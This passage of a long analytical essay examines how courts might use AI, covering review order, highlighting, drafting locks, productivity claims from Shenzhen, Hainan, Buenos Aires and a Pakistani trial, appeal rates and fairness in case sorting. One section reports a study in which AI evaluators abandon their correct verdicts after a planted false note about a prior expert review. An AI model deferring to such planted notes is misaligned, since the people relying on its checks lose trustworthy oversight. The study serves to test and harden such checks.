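A court could instead let the machine go first at finding pages and let the attorney go first at deciding. The screen would show every passage about the last payment but hide "satisfied" or "not satisfied" until the attorney had entered an answer. If comparing the answers took another half minute, the court would keep about two thirds of the saving. (The software would have to show all the dates it found, because passages chosen to support its own answer would give that answer away.)

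One recent trial seems to point the other way. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (2026), which Midwest Frontier AI describes, Nick Bednar and three other law professors at the University of Minnesota ran an experiment with about 100 students. Those who used AI early did better later, even after losing access to it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, told Law360 for *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* that the AI had helped students understand the governing law. Their first task was to write a memo that brought together the law from a set of materials. This is very different from reading a proposed verdict, so the two findings may well be compatible, since early help with the law can be useful even if an early answer is harmful.

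### Citations, highlights and summaries

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, randomly assigned the 206 law students to four groups, which saw highlighting, a one-sentence summary, both or neither on screen. Each student read three legal complaints, answered factual questions about them and judged whether the plaintiff should win.

Students took 1,338 seconds on average without AI and 941 with highlighting. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both were faster than those without AI but slower than those with only highlighting, though that last difference is statistically weak. Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group.

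The highlighting was a by-product of the summary. The model gave each word a weight as it wrote its sentence, and the screen shaded the heavier words in darker blue. Nielsen and colleagues were surprised that the shading worked, because nobody had designed it to answer the questions.

For a court, it matters more that the highlighting didn't seem to distort the reading. Every second, the website recorded which lines were visible. Students with highlights were as likely to scroll to the end as students without them, and in a parallel study both groups divided their time between the parts of a complaint in the same way. Their views on who should win did not shift either.

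The trial doesn't show what happens when the machine highlights the wrong passages, because Nielsen and colleagues chose only complaints for which two attorneys had approved the AI's summary. (Both approved 58 of the 100 they rated.) It also doesn't show that all summaries are useless. A one-sentence summary such as "Defendant wrongfully attempted to collect a debt" could hardly help anyone answer detailed questions about a complaint. A two-page summary of a 300-page motion might save hours, but it could also leave out much more.

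Some lawyers would choose the summary anyway. In interviews for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), four participants preferred AI summaries to a tool that emphasises the important words in the full text. One said that summaries suit people who might otherwise avoid reading, which is slightly worrying if the reader is a judge.

A summary is safer when it links to the record. In *Judging AI* (2025), a federal judge describes testing AI on the record of a Texas voting-rights trial with about 80 witnesses and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The tool summarised the testimony on curbside voting within seconds and linked each statement to the transcript. An intern's summary was more focused, but the judge used the tool's summary as a starting point for finding evidence and followed its links where it seemed shallow.

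*CourtNav* (2026) tested a tool for long Indian court files and found that taking readers straight to the right paragraph cut searches by content from minutes to seconds. The Los Angeles assistant, which combined quotations with links, improved both speed and accuracy. Worledge and colleagues think this may be the first time people working with AI on a legal task have improved on both.

A citation shows where a statement came from, and a highlight leaves the surrounding text in view, but neither reveals a page that the software failed to find. For a first system, linked passages and highlighting seem the best choice, with summaries reserved for records too long for anyone to read in full.

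### When the drafting starts

Scott Schlegel, a judge on a Louisiana court of appeal, sets out the most detailed sequence for drafting in *AI in Chambers* (2025), a guide for judges' offices. The sequence has ten phases, and the first allows no generative AI. In that phase, the judge reads the briefs and the record, does some legal research, settles the direction of the analysis and decides whether AI is suitable for the case.

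The AI then prepares a memo that sets out the facts and both sides' arguments without a conclusion. To test whether the AI has understood the case, the judge asks it for the strongest argument for the trial court's ruling, then the best counterargument, and for facts that one party stresses and the other ignores. Staff record the AI's mistakes to learn where it tends to fail.

The judge asks for a draft only in the fifth phase and gives the result and the reasons in the request. Later, a person checks every citation and every factual statement against the record. Once a month, the office compares rulings written with and without AI.

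In *The Order of Work*, Schlegel proposes building this order into the court's software. The system first checks deadlines, page limits and citations. The AI tools for organising the case then stay locked until a clerk or staff attorney certifies that they have considered the filings and made an initial analysis. The drafting tools unlock only after the judge has also reviewed the record, discussed the case with that person and set a direction.

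A lock is better than a written policy because a tired judge can't skip it, but clicking to certify an analysis doesn't prove that anyone did it. The supposedly neutral memo also includes only some of the facts, as any summary does. Schlegel offers the guide as one judge's evolving approach and has not tested it against other ways of working. He advises courts to start with small matters, such as rulings made before the final judgment.

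Schlegel's order also removes the extra work of rejecting a machine's draft, because the machine writes for whichever result the judge has chosen. Something similar may already happen in Shenzhen. Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges there make an initial decision, have the model generate reasons for it, and then revise those reasons. Liu and Li expect this pattern to last.

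A judge who writes out the reasons for a decision sometimes finds that they don't hold up, and changes the result. If a model drafts the reasons instead, the judge may never notice the problem, because a model asked to justify a weak decision will usually produce something presentable. The court can restore part of this check by having the model also draft the best case for the losing side, which takes the software seconds to write and the judge perhaps five minutes to read.

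The federal judge in the Texas case had AI draft a ruling only after publishing the real one. The first draft, by a 2024 model, was 12 pages long, but only two or three pages were relevant. It adopted the plaintiffs' legal standard, as the judge had, but the judge suspected it did so only because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. Current models should stay on the subject better, but a court would still want to know whether a longer brief gives a party an advantage.

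### What the machine may write

A court could also restrict the draft's content, for example by making the machine reason in the categories of established law, as a human judge must. *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse, 2026) tests whether this restrains an AI clerk.

In one study, seven language models received neutral descriptions of 13 European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of assembly. The models had to predict whether the state had violated that right and write the reasons. With the facts alone, they matched the court's result 73% of the time. Instructing them to follow the court's usual four-stage analysis raised this by two percentage points, which could be chance, and didn't improve the reasons.

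Giving the models legal material worked better. Passages from the court's own guide to its case law raised accuracy to 80%, and a structured map of legal questions and precedents raised it to 87%. The best version merged the two into an outline of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider, and it reached 96%. Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine strongly guides the models, but in their results the improvement came mainly from the legal materials, and requiring the models to reason in legal terms did very little by itself.

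The figures are rough, because each of the 13 cases counts for nearly eight percentage points and the judgments may have been in some of the models' training data. More material didn't always help. GPT-5, at its higher reasoning setting, fell from 11 correct cases to seven when it received only the passages.

The researchers also had other models grade the quality of each ruling's reasons and of the legal material behind them. Rulings with the right result tended to get higher grades, but in a random pair with one right and one wrong result, the right one got the higher grade only about 60% of the time. Well-written reasons therefore give a judge reviewing a draft only weak evidence that its result is correct.

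Engel and colleagues also worry that parties will write their filings to steer the machine. Their experiment doesn't settle this, because the models read the court's neutral descriptions, not slanted briefs.

A model that follows the law closely may also leave out something judges consider. *Judge AI* (2025) repeated on GPT-4o an experiment previously run on 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges had done the opposite. Readers will disagree about which approach needs correcting, but if a court thinks mercy has a place in a type of case, the judge will have to add it to the draft.

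A sensible rule for most courts would be that the AI drafts only in support of a result the judge has chosen, cites only legal texts the court has supplied, and makes no findings about whether a witness told the truth.

### Can a second model check the first?

A second model costs very little, so a court might use one to check the first one's work. But the second model may accept the first one's output too readily, much as a person would.

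In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied AI evaluators that judge whether another AI has completed a task. The evaluators could check the work themselves by running code, querying databases and inspecting files. Even so, adding a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion overturned up to 40% of an evaluator's correct verdicts.

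In one example, the evaluator confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work anyway. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the model likewise investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These models changed their verdicts more often when they had investigated more. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the material reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

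Brown and colleagues then tried four remedies on one of the models:

| Remedy | Correct verdicts the false note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Written lessons from the model's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Duty to cite evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass over negative verdicts | 16% | 29% |

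The warning also removed more than half of the useful corrections, which Brown and colleagues regard as a serious drawback. It is probably a minor one when the evaluator is good. Suppose the evaluator is right in 93 of 100 cases and a note contradicts it every time. Without the warning, about 17 correct verdicts become wrong and two wrong ones become correct. With the warning, about five become wrong and one becomes correct.

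These were software and search tasks, and a court file may be harder or easier to verify. Still, a court has a simpler option than any of the four. It can have both models read the file separately, without showing the second what the first concluded, and use ordinary software to send their disagreements to a person.

Two models can also make the same mistake. The Los Angeles assistant was wrong on about 7% of requirements. If a second model were wrong equally often and half of its errors were the same ones, the two would disagree on 7% of requirements, and a person who checked only those would find half of the first model's errors. If the models shared nearly all their errors, their disagreements would reveal almost none of them. A court can measure how many errors they share by running both on decided files. It should probably use models from different companies, though that doesn't guarantee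 different mistakes.

### Time, quotas and records

All these arrangements depend on the judge having time to use them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathologists moved from their own estimates towards an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway, and further under time pressure.

Zheng reports 744 cases per judge in Shenzhen in 2025. A judge who works 2,000 hours a year would have two hours and 41 minutes for each case, including the hearing, down from about four hours a year earlier. The AI may have taken over the work that filled the difference, but if a court raises its quota until new cases take up all the time saved, judges have no time to check the AI's work. It would be safer to reserve a fixed share of the time saved, say a quarter, for review.

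Rules can make it harder to disagree with the system than to agree with it. According to Agudo and colleagues, an official needs a second person to validate a change to a RisCanvi rating but can confirm a rating with one click. A court that demands reasons only for overrides creates the same imbalance. It could instead ask for one sentence naming the page that settled the point, whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees. At 15 seconds each, this would take about 125 hours a year for the 30,000 requests in Los Angeles. Nobody seems to have tested whether it helps, and reviewers could soon start pasting in the same sentence. Recording who relied on what also matters because, according to Wu and Lin, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer can all blame the system when a criminal sentence turns out to be wrong.

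Planting old files with known mistakes, as described earlier, is easier to defend. If the Los Angeles court planted one such file for every 100, it would need about 300 a year and some 20 hours of attorneys' time. The attorneys should know that such files exist, and the software has to remove them before anyone signs a judgment. This method hasn't been tried in courts either, but it measures what the court cares about, whether people catch mistakes.

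Logs can record changes to the draft as well as reading times, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that an ordinary website can track reading in fine detail. If the figures go into a judge's performance review, though, judges will learn to leave files open while they make coffee. A court should use them to adjust the workload and the software. (Training for the specific tool may matter as well, which is one thing a trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan set out to measure.)

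### A procedure for a small-claims court

Suppose a small-claims court hears 3,000 disputed cases a year. In one of them, a tenant wants a deposit of €900 back and the landlord blames the tenant for a ruined carpet. Neither has a lawyer. Apart from the hearing, the judge now spends about 15 minutes reading and 35 minutes writing. The court could arrange the work like this:

1. The software checks the fee, the deadlines and the delivery of the papers, and numbers and links the pages. It says nothing about who should win.
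2. The judge reads the claim, the answer and the documents they rely on, then hears the parties. (15 minutes, plus the hearing)
3. The judge enters a provisional result: the winner, the amount and the two or three facts that decide the case, with page numbers. The software saves the entry and locks it. (3 minutes)
4. The software shows a linked list of each side's arguments, which a model has prepared without seeing the judge's entry. The judge looks for any that the entry fails to answer. (4 minutes)
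5. The judge keeps or changes the result and gives one sentence of reasons in either case. (1 minute)
6. The drafting tool unlocks. It writes reasons for the judge's result, using the judge's findings and the court's collection of legal texts, and links every factual statement to a page.
7. The judge opens the links behind the deciding facts, reads the draft to the end, corrects it and signs. (7 minutes)
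8. The court plants an error in one draft in 50 and gives a random sample of finished cases a full second review.

This procedure takes 30 minutes instead of 50, which would save the court 1,000 hours a year, not counting the last step. A judge who only read and signed a finished draft would need perhaps eight minutes, so the procedure saves about half as much time as that would. In the deposit case, the fourth step might turn up the tenant's remark that the carpet was already 12 years old, which the judge had read and forgotten.

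When a claim is unanswered, the software has no opposing arguments to list, so it should list the legal requirements instead. It should show the judge the relevant passages but hide its own answers until the judge has entered an answer.

### Signs that review has become approval

Most of the warning signs have an innocent explanation, so a court should follow them up before it accuses anyone of not reading.

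| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Judges sign nearly all drafts without edits | The drafts are good | See whether judges edit the drafts with planted errors |
| Judges sign faster than anyone could read the draft | They read it on paper | Ask them, and compare with colleagues |
| Provisional results appear seconds after the file opens, in the same words each time | The judge took notes at the hearing | Compare the entry with the notes |
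| Judges who change their minds nearly always move towards the machine's answer | The machine noticed something | Have a colleague read those files without seeing either answer |
| Nobody opens the linked pages | The judge remembers them | Look at cases decided without a hearing |
| Planted errors get through | The errors were too subtle | Give the same files to reviewers who have plenty of time |

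Reading times need a realistic standard. A 1,200-word ruling takes about five minutes to read, so a judge who signs it after 40 seconds on the screen has probably not read it there. The standard for the file should be the time needed to check the pages that matter. In Los Angeles, four minutes for 55 pages is about four seconds a page, which is too little to read the whole file but could be enough for a decent check of seven requirements.

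Planted errors are the best evidence of the six, because they show directly whether the review works. If judges catch 70% of them in January and 30% in June, the court should withdraw the drafts for that type of case. It should then first check whether the quota is too high, because a reminder to be careful won't help much when a judge has 30 files to finish by Friday.

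## Measuring whether the court really saves time

Deciding before reading the AI's draft, opening links and giving sample cases a second review all use up time that the AI was supposed to save. To find out how much is left, a court has to specify which time it is measuring, because a tool can cut the time spent on one step of a case by 80% without shortening the wait for the people who sue.

### Four measures

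A hypothetical court has ten judges. Each spends 1,600 hours a year on cases and closes 400, at four hours per case. Drafting takes one of those four hours. The court buys a tool that cuts drafting to 12 minutes per case, including checking.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting time per case | 60 minutes | 12 minutes | −80% |
| Judge's time per case | 4 hours | 3 hours 12 minutes | −20% |
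| Cases closed per judge per year | 400 | 420 | +5% |
| Backlog at the end of the year | 3,000 | 3,000 | none |

The judge's time per case falls by only a fifth, because reading and hearing the case take as long as before. That would still let each judge close 500 cases a year. But every case needs a hearing, and the court has rooms and clerks for only 4,200 hearings a year, so each of its ten judges closes 420. People also file more cases, 4,200 a year instead of 4,000. The court therefore closes as many cases as it receives, and the backlog stays at 3,000.

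Each judge also has 256 hours left over. If judges use those hours to read difficult files more carefully, that may be the tool's greatest benefit to the court, but none of the four measures would show it.

Working time also differs from waiting time. A case that waits five months for an expert's report doesn't end noticeably sooner because the judge wrote the ruling in 12 minutes. Most of the impressive figures about AI in courts, such as the claim that Victor cut a 40-minute task to a few seconds, describe a single step.

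### Subtracting the costs

A simple formula for the hours a drafting tool saves in a year is:

Net saving = *N* × (*w* − *u* − *k* − *b* × *w*) − *R*

*N* is the number of rulings, and *w* is the time it takes to write one without the tool. Operating the tool takes *u*, and checking the draft takes *k*. A share *b* of the drafts is so bad that the judge starts again from scratch, which takes the full *w*. *R* is the time people spend each year running the system, including training and audits.

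Suppose a court writes 10,000 rulings a year, and each takes 60 minutes without the tool. Operating the tool takes five minutes per ruling and checking the draft takes 15. Judges reject one draft in five and write those rulings from scratch. The average saving is then 28 minutes per ruling, or 4,667 hours a year. The court also trains 100 judges for nine hours each, employs a technician for 1,800 hours and spends 500 hours on audits, which reduces the saving to 1,467 hours. A vendor that counted only the time spent operating the tool would advertise a saving of 9,167 hours.

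This court would lose time if judges had to throw away more than about 35% of the drafts. It would also spend another 1,000 hours if errors in the drafts raised the share of cases that return for correction or a new hearing from 2% to 4%, and each of those cases took five hours.

Judges' hours and technicians' hours aren't interchangeable. A court that is short of judges may gladly use 1,800 hours of a technician's time to free 1,500 hours of its judges' time, but it should then say that it freed those hours by using other people's time.

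### Shenzhen's 744 cases

Shenzhen reports cases per judge, which is a better measure than the speed of a single step. Zheng reports an average of 744 in 2025, 249 more than the year before, which implies 495 in 2024. But Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*, from 2024, gives "nearly 600". From that baseline, the increase would be about 25% instead of 50%.

The two baselines may count different things. A court can count every case assigned to a judge, including those left over from the previous year, or only the cases the judge closes. It can also include or leave out the enforcement of earlier judgments. Another possibility is that the figure of nearly 600 is for 2023, which would mean that output per judge fell in the year the AI system arrived and then rose steeply.

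Newsgd's monthly figures closely match the lower baseline. The system started in June 2024. From July to September, civil and commercial judges closed 49 cases a month each, 16 more than a year earlier, so the earlier rate was 33. Six months at 33 and six at 49 make 492, close to the 495 that the court's later figures imply. This may be a coincidence, since the 495 covers all the city's judges. If the match is not a coincidence, the 2025 average of 62 cases a month is nearly double the rate before the system started.

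The number of judges also affects the same monthly figures. Total civil and commercial closures rose by 31% in those three months, while closures per judge rose by 48.5%. If both figures count the same cases, the number of judges must have fallen by about 12%, from roughly 670 to 590. About a third of the gain per judge would then come from dividing the total by fewer judges. The remaining judges did close more cases each, but they may have worked longer hours to do it.

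Part of the rise in 2025 probably has nothing to do with AI, because people in China brought more cases for courts to close. The Supreme People's Court reported that courts nationwide closed 8.9% more cases than in 2024. If Shenzhen's judges had kept pace with that growth, they would have gone from 495 cases to about 539, which accounts for 44 of the 249 additional cases. First-instance civil and commercial closures grew by 18.9%, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2026), and at that rate the general trend would account for 94.

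That leaves at least 155 cases per judge to explain, and AI is a plausible cause of many of them. Newsgd reports that the system cut document preparation from an hour to less than five minutes. If a judge works 2,000 hours a year and used to spend an hour preparing documents for every case, saving 55 minutes on each would raise output from 495 cases a year to about 640. Faster drafting alone therefore doesn't explain the rise to 744, even if we generously assume that judges used to do all this work themselves and now spend no time checking the drafts.

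Avoiding a second hearing may well save more time than drafting faster. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, described a loan dispute in which the system flagged inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates, which helped her resolve the case in one hearing.

But the court may also have hired more assistants, received a larger share of simple debt claims, settled more cases through mediation or raised its quotas. It may have divided one dispute with 200 customers into 200 cases, which a judge can close almost as quickly as one. To separate these causes, the court would have to publish how many cases of each type it closed, how many judges and assistants it had, and how many hours they worked.

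Comparisons with other courts help only a little. Shenzhen's average per judge is 261 above that of Guangdong, its province, and about twice the 2024 national average of 354, according to AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026). But Shenzhen's judges already averaged 495 in 2024, well above the national figure, so the gap doesn't measure AI's effect. Comparing cases within the city is also hard, because the system was used in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases within months of its launch.

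The planned expansion to other cities offers a better test. AsiaNews reports that 23 courts in 11 provinces have already adopted the system. If the Supreme People's Court set the order of the expansion at random, it could compare cities that start early with those still waiting. This would also show whether courts without Shenzhen's technology companies and specialists can get the same results, which AsiaNews questions.

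### Hainan and Buenos Aires

The high court of Hainan, an island province in southern China, has a system that extracts facts and helps draft judgments. The Blavatnik School of Government reports that the system cuts the time courts take to produce judgments by over 50%, the time for written judgments by 70%, and the time for drafting procedural documents by up to 90%.

The largest figure is for the smallest task, and "up to" makes it a maximum rather than an average. The other two are harder to interpret because it isn't clear how producing a judgment differs from writing one. Suppose producing a judgment includes all the judge's work on the case. If writing takes 70% less time and nothing else changes, the total can fall by 50% only if writing used to take up about 71% of it. That is plausible for near-identical drunk-driving cases, but much less so for a contested trial with witnesses.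 If the 50% figure instead measures calendar time, most of the saving must come from shorter waits, which drafting software can hardly affect.

The Blavatnik School of Government gives no sample, period or comparison group for these figures, and no count of closed or pending cases. The figures may be accurate for the documents that were timed, but they are not evidence that people in Hainan get their rulings sooner.

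Prometea, a tool that drafts legal opinions for prosecutors in Buenos Aires, is said to have raised output from 130 cases a month to 490. With the same staff and hours, the time per case would have to fall by 73%. Faster drafting could save that much only if drafting had taken up at least 73% of the work. That is possible in an office that mostly writes opinions in repetitive cases, but not in a trial court that spends its days in hearings. The claim could therefore be true, but it is of little use for predicting what a court would gain. Judging it even for the prosecutors would require knowing whether the staff and the mix of cases stayed the same, and how many drafts the prosecutors rewrote.

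### The trial in Pakistan

The strongest study of AI and court output comes from Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to test an assistant called JudgeGPT, which shares its name with the paper by Ferrari and colleagues. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had almost 1.9 million pending cases in 2024.

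JudgeGPT is a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, it searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes, gives the model the ten best-matching passages, and links its answer to them in footnotes. The team randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
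- 182 judges received only the general course.

The first group is much larger because the academy wanted more judges to have the tool and the training. Both courses had six 90-minute evening lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check the sources.

Training made a large difference to how much judges used the tool. After 40 weeks, judges who took the targeted course had sent more than 200 prompts on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those who took the general course. The targeted course also led judges to use the tool more for improving their own text and summarising documents, and less for open legal questions, where invented answers are a greater risk. In about a fifth of conversations, judges delegated something substantial to the tool, such as the choice of outcome or the reasoning.

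#### Where the 6.3% comes from

In the best-known result, districts with more trained judges closed more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with the median share of trained judges, 20%, closed 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average of about 29,200. Judges with the tool didn't report longer hours or a heavier workload.

This estimate tests whether closures rose more in districts where the first 487 judges to take the targeted course, in March and April 2024, made up a larger share of the bench. It does not compare the three groups of judges because Pakistan's court statistics cover districts, not individual judges, and the latest available year was 2024. The two smaller groups only started in February 2025.

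The result held up in several checks. It stayed positive when the team left out one region at a time. When they shuffled the treatment at random 1,000 times, the shuffles rarely produced an effect as large. Before the course, the districts where many judges would be trained also looked much like the others.

The 6.3% estimate should still be treated with caution, partly because the implied effect on each trained judge seems too large. In an average district of 20 judges, it implies that each trained judge closed 38.5 more cases a month, a third more than the usual 115. But the logs recorded only about ten conversations per account each month from March to August 2024, so each conversation would have had to lead to nearly four more closed cases. A judge might reuse one good template many times, but it is hard to believe that this happened on average.

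Pakistan's courts also had an unusual year in 2024. They closed almost 5 million cases, up from 3.3 million in 2023 and 1.8 million in 2022. The 2024 increase was 50%, the same as Shenzhen's, though fewer than a third of trial judges had JudgeGPT at any point that year. A ministry that compared only the totals could have credited the tool with the whole increase. Mehmood and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average change across districts. But a 50% rise adds far more cases in a large city than in a small district, so a few large districts could still distort the comparison.

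The paper's summary statistics add to this worry, because they list a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, which can't be more than 1. This may be a harmless error in the table, but if the calculation used that value, one district could account for much of the result. A version of the calculation that uses the number of trained judges instead of their share also finds an increase, but a much less certain one.

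The number of trained judges in a district depended on sign-ups as well as chance, since the team could assign only judges who had signed up. Districts with many keen judges may have been about to improve anyway. Mehmood and colleagues also added closures and appeals to their outcomes after registering the trial, once they had access to the records.

The findings on training and use are therefore much firmer than the finding on closures. Court statistics for 2025 should provide better evidence on closures, because another 492 judges took the targeted course in the autumn of 2024. For the same reason, nobody yet knows whether judges who have the tool but not the targeted training close any more cases.

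#### What it costs, and who still uses it

Running JudgeGPT cost about $2,400 a month, or $6 per active user. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that every dollar spent saves $38.50, because eight judges with the tool could do the work of ten without it. They say this is a benchmark for capacity and that no court has cut its staff. The calculation depends on the figure of 38.5 additional cases a month being correct, and it leaves out the labour of building, maintaining and supporting the system. It also leaves out the time judges spend in training, where nine hours of lectures for 1,197 judges come to almost 10,800 hours, not counting any homework.

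Use has also declined. In March 2025, 692 judges and other account holders logged in at least once. In May 2026, 234 of 1,531 did. If the tool let judges close a third more cases, more of them would probably have kept using it. But some may have switched to newer commercial chatbots, in which case JudgeGPT's logs would understate how much AI they use. Even in the group without JudgeGPT, 55% said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week, so the trial compares a court-built assistant with whatever tools judges found for themselves.

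#### Help on request is not a first pass

Judges chose when to use JudgeGPT and what to ask it. A judge could use it to polish one difficult order and ignore it in the next 50 cases. In a compulsory first pass, the software processes every case, including those where it's useless or wrong, and the judge has to deal with the result each time.

Having AI work on each case before the judge does could make the savings larger or smaller. A first pass can save time in cases where a judge wouldn't have thought to ask for help, but it also adds checking to cases the judge could have decided in five minutes. Judges who choose when to use a tool will tend to choose the cases where it helps most, so a court can't estimate its total saving by multiplying their saving per use by its whole caseload. The risks also differ, because a judge who receives a finished draft may not have formed a view, while one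 who asks for a grammar check has already written a decision. The trial therefore supports giving judges a good assistant and teaching them to use it, but it provides little evidence about AI that works on a case first.

### Two Chinese studies with comparison groups

There is one large study of sorting. Starting in 2014, Chinese courts stopped letting a senior judge or staff member assign cases, partly to prevent people from arranging for a friendly judge. Eight provinces switched to random assignment and 18 to machine-learning systems that match cases with judges. *Algorithm as Manager* (Zuo, 2025) used 66 million case documents to compare provinces that had switched with those that had not yet switched.

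Machine-learning assignment did not significantly change court performance, which Zuo measured with an index of cases processed, appeals and reversals. It didn't change the effort judges put into their rulings either, as measured by length, reasoning and the number of legal provisions cited. Random assignment slightly lowered performance, by 0.05 standard deviations, mostly because of more appeals, and effort, by 0.11 standard deviations.

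This is probably because experienced judges used to get somewhat more of the complex cases. Random assignment ended that pattern, while the machine-learning systems preserved part of it, presumably because they had learned from past assignments. A system that copies what the staff used to do is unlikely to do much better than they did. It may still be worth having if it makes favouritism harder or saves staff time, but the index measures neither.

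The study is a preliminary draft and covers only which judge gets a case, not whether the case goes to a quick or a full track. Still, it is a reason not to assume that smarter sorting alone will raise output.

*AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness* (Lou, 2025) reports better results for a simpler task, transcribing hearings. Chinese courts introduced transcription software and later held trials without a clerk in the room. Using a similar comparison over time, Lou found that trials became significantly more efficient without adding to judges' workload. Because the clerk is free for other work, the court can benefit even if judges spend the same amount of time on each case.

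### Why appeal rates are a weak measure of quality

Courts that report more closed cases often cite appeal rates to show that quality hasn't suffered. In Pakistan, the appeal rate fell in districts with a larger share of trained judges. At the median share, the estimated drop was about one appeal per 6,000 closed cases, and under the strictest statistical corrections, it could easily be due to chance.

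Even a real decline in the quality of rulings would barely change the number of appeals. If 5% of the 1,848 additional cases ended in a wrong ruling that a slower judge would have avoided, there would be 92 wrong rulings. Roughly 2% of closed cases in Pakistan lead to an appeal within the trial courts, so those 92 would add about two appeals in a district that already has more than 500 a year. Losers with a good case are more likely to appeal, but the number would have to be many times higher before anyone noticed. Appeals to the higher courts take years, so Mehmood and colleagues could not include the results of those appeals.

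The mix of cases can also change the appeal rate. Officials in Beijing presented a drop in first-instance appeals as a sign of quality. The rate was 2.88% in 2025, down by 19.5%, according to *2025年全国法院审结一审民商事案件653.6万件*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua (Feng, 2026). That implies a rate of about 3.6% the year before. But the courts also closed 18.9% more civil and commercial cases. If the additional cases were simple ones that nobody appealed, and nothing else changed, the rate would have fallen to 3.0% without any improvement in the rulings, which would account for about four fifths of the decline.

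Appeals also depend on people's money, their knowledge and how they expect the higher court to rule, and they are rare in debt cases where the defendant never responded. Longer, more polished drafts may make losing parties less likely to appeal, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Judges have a reason to talk parties out of appealing if their court treats a low appeal rate as an achievement.

Mehmood and colleagues also had a language model compare the writing in pairs of opinions by the same judge, one from before the course and one from after, with nothing to show which was which. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for judges without the tool. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model about as often as with each other, roughly 70% of the time. This comparison is more informative than appeals,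 but the judges handed in the opinions as part of the course and may have picked good ones. The difference is also statistically weak, and a reader who sees only the opinion can't tell whether it left out an important fact. Checking that requires rereading a random sample of whole files.

### More cases to close

A court that speeds up may attract more cases, because a creditor who can get a judgment in two months instead of ten has more reason to sue. This would add to the increase in cases from cheaper filing.

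In Brazil, lawyers are using AI to file cases and judges are using it to close them. If AI led lawyers to file only 5% more cases than in 2024, courts would receive almost 2 million more a year, or about 105 per judge. An increase in closures as large as the one estimated for Pakistan would barely keep up with that.

China's figures for 2025 show that a court system can close more cases and still fall further behind. The Supreme People's Court reported that closures rose by 8.9% while accepted cases rose by 10.8%. In first-instance civil and commercial cases, closures rose by 18.9% and new cases by 22%, according to GMT8 Press. These figures don't show how much of the growth AI caused, since a weak economy also leads to unpaid debts and lawsuits.

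More filings aren't necessarily a failure. Some of the new plaintiffs will be people with good claims who could never afford a lawyer, and a court that hears them while its backlog stays the same is doing more for the public than before. Others will be companies that file thousands of barely checked complaints. A court can begin to tell the two apart by recording who files, how many claims each plaintiff brings and how many of those claims are defective.

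## Testing whether the sorting is fair

A court that records who files defective claims can also find out which people its sorter serves badly. It should compare the sorter with the court's previous process, which may not have been very fair either.

Delay itself harms people. People have died waiting for disability decisions, and Ferrari and colleagues cite a backlog of 40 million cases in India's lower courts. Overworked reviewers also miss defects, as the audit in Los Angeles showed.

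The result can also depend on which judge gets the case. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) revisits an experiment in which 61 US federal judges decided which state's law applied to a car accident. Under Nebraska law, the injured passenger would receive $750,000 for pain and similar losses, while Kansas law capped the sum at $250,000. The judges who read one of the file's eight versions split 54% to 46%. A sorter that handles every file the same way could remove some of this luck, but it will also repeat any unfairness every time.

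### Why the errors can't all be equal

Suppose a court receives 10,000 debt claims from each of two districts, Northside and Southside. In Northside, 2% of claims have a defect that requires full review. In Southside, 8% do, perhaps because the debt buyers active there keep worse records. In both districts, the sorter flags 85% of the defective claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Northside | Southside |
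|---|---|---|
| Defective claims | 200 | 800 |
| Flagged correctly | 170 | 680 |
| Flagged wrongly | 980 | 920 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 43% |
| Missed cases | 30 | 120 |
| Share of the quick track that is defective | 0.3% | 1.4% |

People facing a defective claim have the same chance of a full review in either district. But only 15% of Northside flags are correct, so reviewers may learn to take them less seriously. And quick-track claims from Southside are about four times as likely to be defective as those from Northside.

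The court could try to make the flags equally reliable by raising the cut-off for Northside. At the high cut-off from the earlier example, the sorter flags 65% of defective claims and 3% of sound ones. With that cut-off, 31% of Northside's flags would be correct. Northside's flags would still be less reliable than Southside's, and the sorter would miss 35% of Northside's defective claims instead of 15%.

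No cleverer choice of cut-offs gets around this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with one equation. In the notation used earlier, *p* is the share of cases that need full review, *s* the sorter's recall and *f* its false-flag rate. If *v* is the share of flags that are right, then:

*f* = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*] × *s*

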